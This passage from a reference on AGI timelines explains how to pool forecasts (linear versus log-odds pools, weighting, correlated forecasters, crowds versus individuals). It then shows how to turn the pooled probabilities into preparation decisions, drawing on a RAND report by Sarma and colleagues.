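|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 70% | 35% | 6% | 30% |
| 2031–2040 | 20% | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| After 2040 or never | 10% | 28% | 79% | 35% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

A reader can make the probabilities total 100% by pooling only the cumulative probabilities and then subtracting, which gives 65% − 30% = 35% for 2031–2040. But the same forecasts then give two answers for that period, 23% and 35%, depending on how the reader divides up the years. A linear pool gives 24% either way.

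For AGI dates, a linear pool is therefore the better default, with a log-odds pool as a check. The log-odds pool would become more attractive if the forecasters had separate evidence and their very low probabilities had proved accurate on similar questions.

### When to average years

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* finds that averaging the years at which forecasts reach a given probability produces the same mean as averaging their probabilities, but always a lower variance. On professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, averaging quantiles was more accurate than averaging probabilities, both when averaging probabilities made the forecast too wide and when it made it too narrow.

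Economists who forecast next year's growth usually expect similar things and differ by about a percentage point, so a value in between is plausible. But AGI forecasts can differ because people disagree about how AI develops. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI between 2028 and 2032 because automated research will speed up progress, and another expects it between 2048 and 2052 because it won't. Averaging the years gives 2038 to 2042, which neither forecaster considers likely. A linear pool averages their probabilities instead, which keeps both ranges and leaves a gap between them.

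Evidence from other fields is also less encouraging. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examines 49 studies in which experts gave ranges for uncertain quantities. In 28 of them, the averaged quantiles failed a statistical test of accuracy at the 5% level. The combined ranges were narrow enough to be informative, but the true values fell inside them less often than they should have.

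Averaging years also fails once a forecast includes "never". The expert panel's overall probability stops at 80% in 2100, so the three illustrative forecasts have no average year for reaching 90%. Averaging years is reasonable when forecasters broadly agree about what will happen and differ only about how fast. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August dates for the Automated Coder come closest to this, since both forecasters use the same model.

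### Choosing the weights

Forecasting researchers have repeatedly found that equal weights are hard to beat. They call this the forecast combination puzzle because weights that reflect each forecaster's accuracy ought to do better. The usual explanation is that people have to estimate those weights from limited data, and the estimates are often wrong.

Suppose two forecasters make unrelated errors, with variances of 1 and 2. The best weights are then two thirds for the more accurate forecaster and one third for the other.

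| Weights | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.67 |
| Equal weights | 0.75 |
| Best weights, given to the wrong forecasters | 1.00 |

Compared with equal weights, the right weights reduce the variance of the average by about a tenth. Giving each forecaster the other's weight increases it by a third, which makes the average no better than the more accurate forecaster alone. This mistake is easy to make when there are only a few resolved questions to judge the forecasters by.

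Unequal weights can be worthwhile when there is good data on forecasters' past performance. In the 49 expert studies, the test rejected averaged quantiles 28 times but performance-weighted forecasts only three times. Those weights were based on the experts' measured records, whereas AGI forecasters have records only on shorter-term questions. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers or superforecasters should count for more.

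Epoch AI's 2023 literature review is a precedent for weighting and pooling AI timelines. It rated the credibility of published forecasts. Among those based on judgment, it gave the highest rating to one by Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records on Metaculus and other platforms. According to Sarma and colleagues, the team combined its members' views by removing the extreme answers and taking the geometric mean of the odds. This gave about a 28% chance of AGI or transformative AI by 2030, and a median of around 2043.

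The review shows that a group can rate forecasts openly instead of just choosing a favorite. But its ratings were opinions about method that nobody could test against outcomes. A 2023 forecast should also get a low weight today, however good its method, because it leaves out nearly four years of progress.

A sensible approach is to start with equal weights and change them only for a reason that can be written down, such as an outdated forecast, a poor match with the milestone or a relevant track record. Weight ratios of up to about three to one leave every forecast with some influence. In the worked example, changing the weights from 3:2:1 in favor of the model to 3:2:1 in favor of the panel lowers the chance by 2030 from 48% to 26%, while switching from the linear to the log-odds pool changes it by only seven points. Leaving out one forecast at a time has an even larger effect. The chance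 is 53% without the panel, 38% without the crowd and 21% without the model. Anyone who reports a single figure should also report this range of 21% to 53%.

### Forecasters who share evidence

Averaging works best when forecasters make different mistakes. If n forecasts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ, their average is only as accurate as this many independent forecasts:

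n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth no more than two.

Many AGI forecasters rely on METR's charts of time horizons. If METR's tasks make AI look more capable than it is, all of their forecast dates will be too early, and adding another forecaster who uses the same charts won't correct the mistake. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over fifty years of research, explains that people who use the usual linear pool typically neglect such correlations between forecasts.

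Agreement may also spread without new evidence. Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, warns that similar timelines may partly reflect information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others hold it. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI company staff often move in the same social circles, which makes them more likely to share errors.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) attributes differences between forecasts to the information people have and how they use it. Two people can read the same article and still rely on different parts of it. One reader of METR's November report might focus on the measured speed-up, while another focuses on how much of the evidence Anthropic redacted. Both of their forecasts are worth having, even though they draw on the same report.

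One remedy is to group forecasts that share most of their evidence, then divide the weight first among the groups and then within each group. If the near-term model and the crowd in the worked example form one group and the panel forms another, the weights become 25%, 25% and 50%. The linear pool then gives 29% by 2030 instead of 37%, and the median moves from about 2034 to about 2039. This strong correction suits forecasts that are nearly copies of each other.

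A smaller correction is enough if the crowd has only partly absorbed the model. Suppose that the model's forecast accounts for a fifth of the crowd's 35%, and the crowd's own opinion, x, for the rest:

0.2 × 70% + 0.8x = 35%

This gives x ≈ 26%. With equal weights, the model gets 40% of the total weight, a third directly and a fifteenth through the crowd. Averaging the model's 70%, the 26% that reflects the crowd's own opinion and the panel's 6% gives each a third of the weight and produces a forecast of 34%.

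Nobody knows the real share, but it is unlikely to be zero, since the Metaculus question page mentions the November update by Lifland and colleagues. Giving both the update and the crowd full weight would count part of the same opinion twice. Treating FutureSearch's tracker as separate from Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra and Metaculus would also double-count, since it contains all four.

### An individual or a crowd

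Individual forecasters deserve extra weight when they have evidence that the crowd lacks. METR's researchers, for example, saw confidential data at Anthropic and could know things that the Metaculus forecasters did not. An individual's forecast may also answer the reader's question more directly. Someone who cares about office work learns more from a careful forecast of office work than from a crowd forecast that depends on when a robot can assemble a model car.

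The case for trusting the crowd over an individual forecaster becomes stronger once the individual's argument is public and people have had time to study it. The crowd forecast then reflects the views of people who found the argument convincing and others who found a mistake in it. A reader who still sides with the individual should be able to say what the others have missed.

Forecasts are harder to combine soon after important news. The Metaculus crowd, for example, has reacted only mildly to METR's report. The crowd may have discounted it because the report's uncertainty is so wide, or may be slow to respond. Readers who suspect a delay can reasonably give newer individual forecasts more weight for a few weeks and then check whether the crowd has caught up.

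Fame is not a good reason to give someone's forecast more weight. Newspapers are more likely to quote someone who expects AGI next year than someone who expects it in 2041, so the best-known forecasts are probably more extreme than a random selection.

### Revisions that people can see coming

FutureSearch argues that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds. If they can, they should treat that as evidence and revise their forecasts now.

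Suppose that someone gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance today. They think there is a 70% chance that next year's models will lead them to say 45%, and a 30% chance that they will say 20%. Their average future forecast is:

0.70 × 45% + 0.30 × 20% = 37.5%

They should say 37.5% now, because they have no reason to hold a lower figure until the models come out.

This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to the median year. The invented forecaster at the start of this reference gave a milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027 and had a median of 2029. If 2027 passes without it and nothing else changes, the median of the remaining 75% is 2031. The forecaster can therefore predict with 75% confidence that the median will move from 2029 to 2031. This is consistent because the other 25% is the chance that the milestone arrives in 2027. A median that slips by a year or two as time passes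 is therefore not in itself a sign of bad forecasting.

Past revisions are also a weak guide to the next one. Forecasts have changed direction twice since 2023, so anyone who extended the latest trend would have been wrong both times. A better reason to expect a revision is a specific fact that the forecast leaves out. The expert panel, for instance, gave its AGI date before METR's report came out, and most of the panelists would probably give an earlier date now. A reader can allow for that by moving the panel's figures earlier or giving them less weight.

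### Using the result

A pooled median is rarely enough for a decision. The linear pool and the log-odds pool with a = 2 both have medians near 2034, but the chance by 2030 is 37% in the linear pool and 16% in the log-odds pool. That difference matters more than the median to someone who needs to be ready by 2030.

What to do with the probability depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. One mistake is to prepare for early AGI that doesn't come, and the other is to be unprepared when it does. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above:

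cost of preparing needlessly / (cost of preparing needlessly + cost of being unprepared)

If being unprepared is four times as bad as preparing needlessly, the threshold is 20%. The linear pool's 37%, the log-odds pool's 30%, and the 26% from the weights that favor the panel all exceed it, so the reader can prepare without settling the argument about pooling. If being unprepared is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33%. Only the linear pool exceeds that, so the choice of rule affects the decision, and the reader might look for a cheaper or reversible way to prepare.

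In a report for RAND, an American policy research organization, Sarma and colleagues warn against taking too far the argument that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared is so much worse. They agree that the consequences could be severe, but if any small chance of disaster were reason enough to act, a government could justify almost unlimited spending on precautions. Money spent on early AGI isn't available for present problems, and rules written too soon can favor large companies over new ones and discourage useful research. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because they are spread out and arrive late.

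Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives. For a government, these include hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking their abilities and setting up forums for international coordination. Other plans make sense only for some arrival dates. For example, a government might impose strict safety requirements in the near future because it thinks AGI may come soon, or wait to see how jobs change because it assumes AGI won't. Anyone who adopts such a plan should state the assumption and decide in advance what evidence would lead them to reconsider.

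The right evidence differs between policies:

- Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, even before a company sells it. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Here Sarma and colleagues advise assuming the earlier plausible dates.
- Support for research, training and computing infrastructure should continue at a steady pace, because these take years to pay off and are costly to stop and restart.
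- Help for workers can respond to measured changes in jobs, wages and productivity. But governments have to set up retraining programs and unemployment insurance beforehand, since that also takes years.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make people reconsider plans based on late AGI. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and the other is AI automating more than half of AI research. If Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 is right, the first has already happened for software that a computer can easily check, but it is still uncertain whether AI can do the same for messier projects.

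They advise against automatic responses to such triggers. AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little each time, partly because people disagreed about what the results meant. A trigger works better as a prompt to review the plan. If AGI might arrive before 2030, the plan needs review more than once a year, and the preparations that take the least time should come first.
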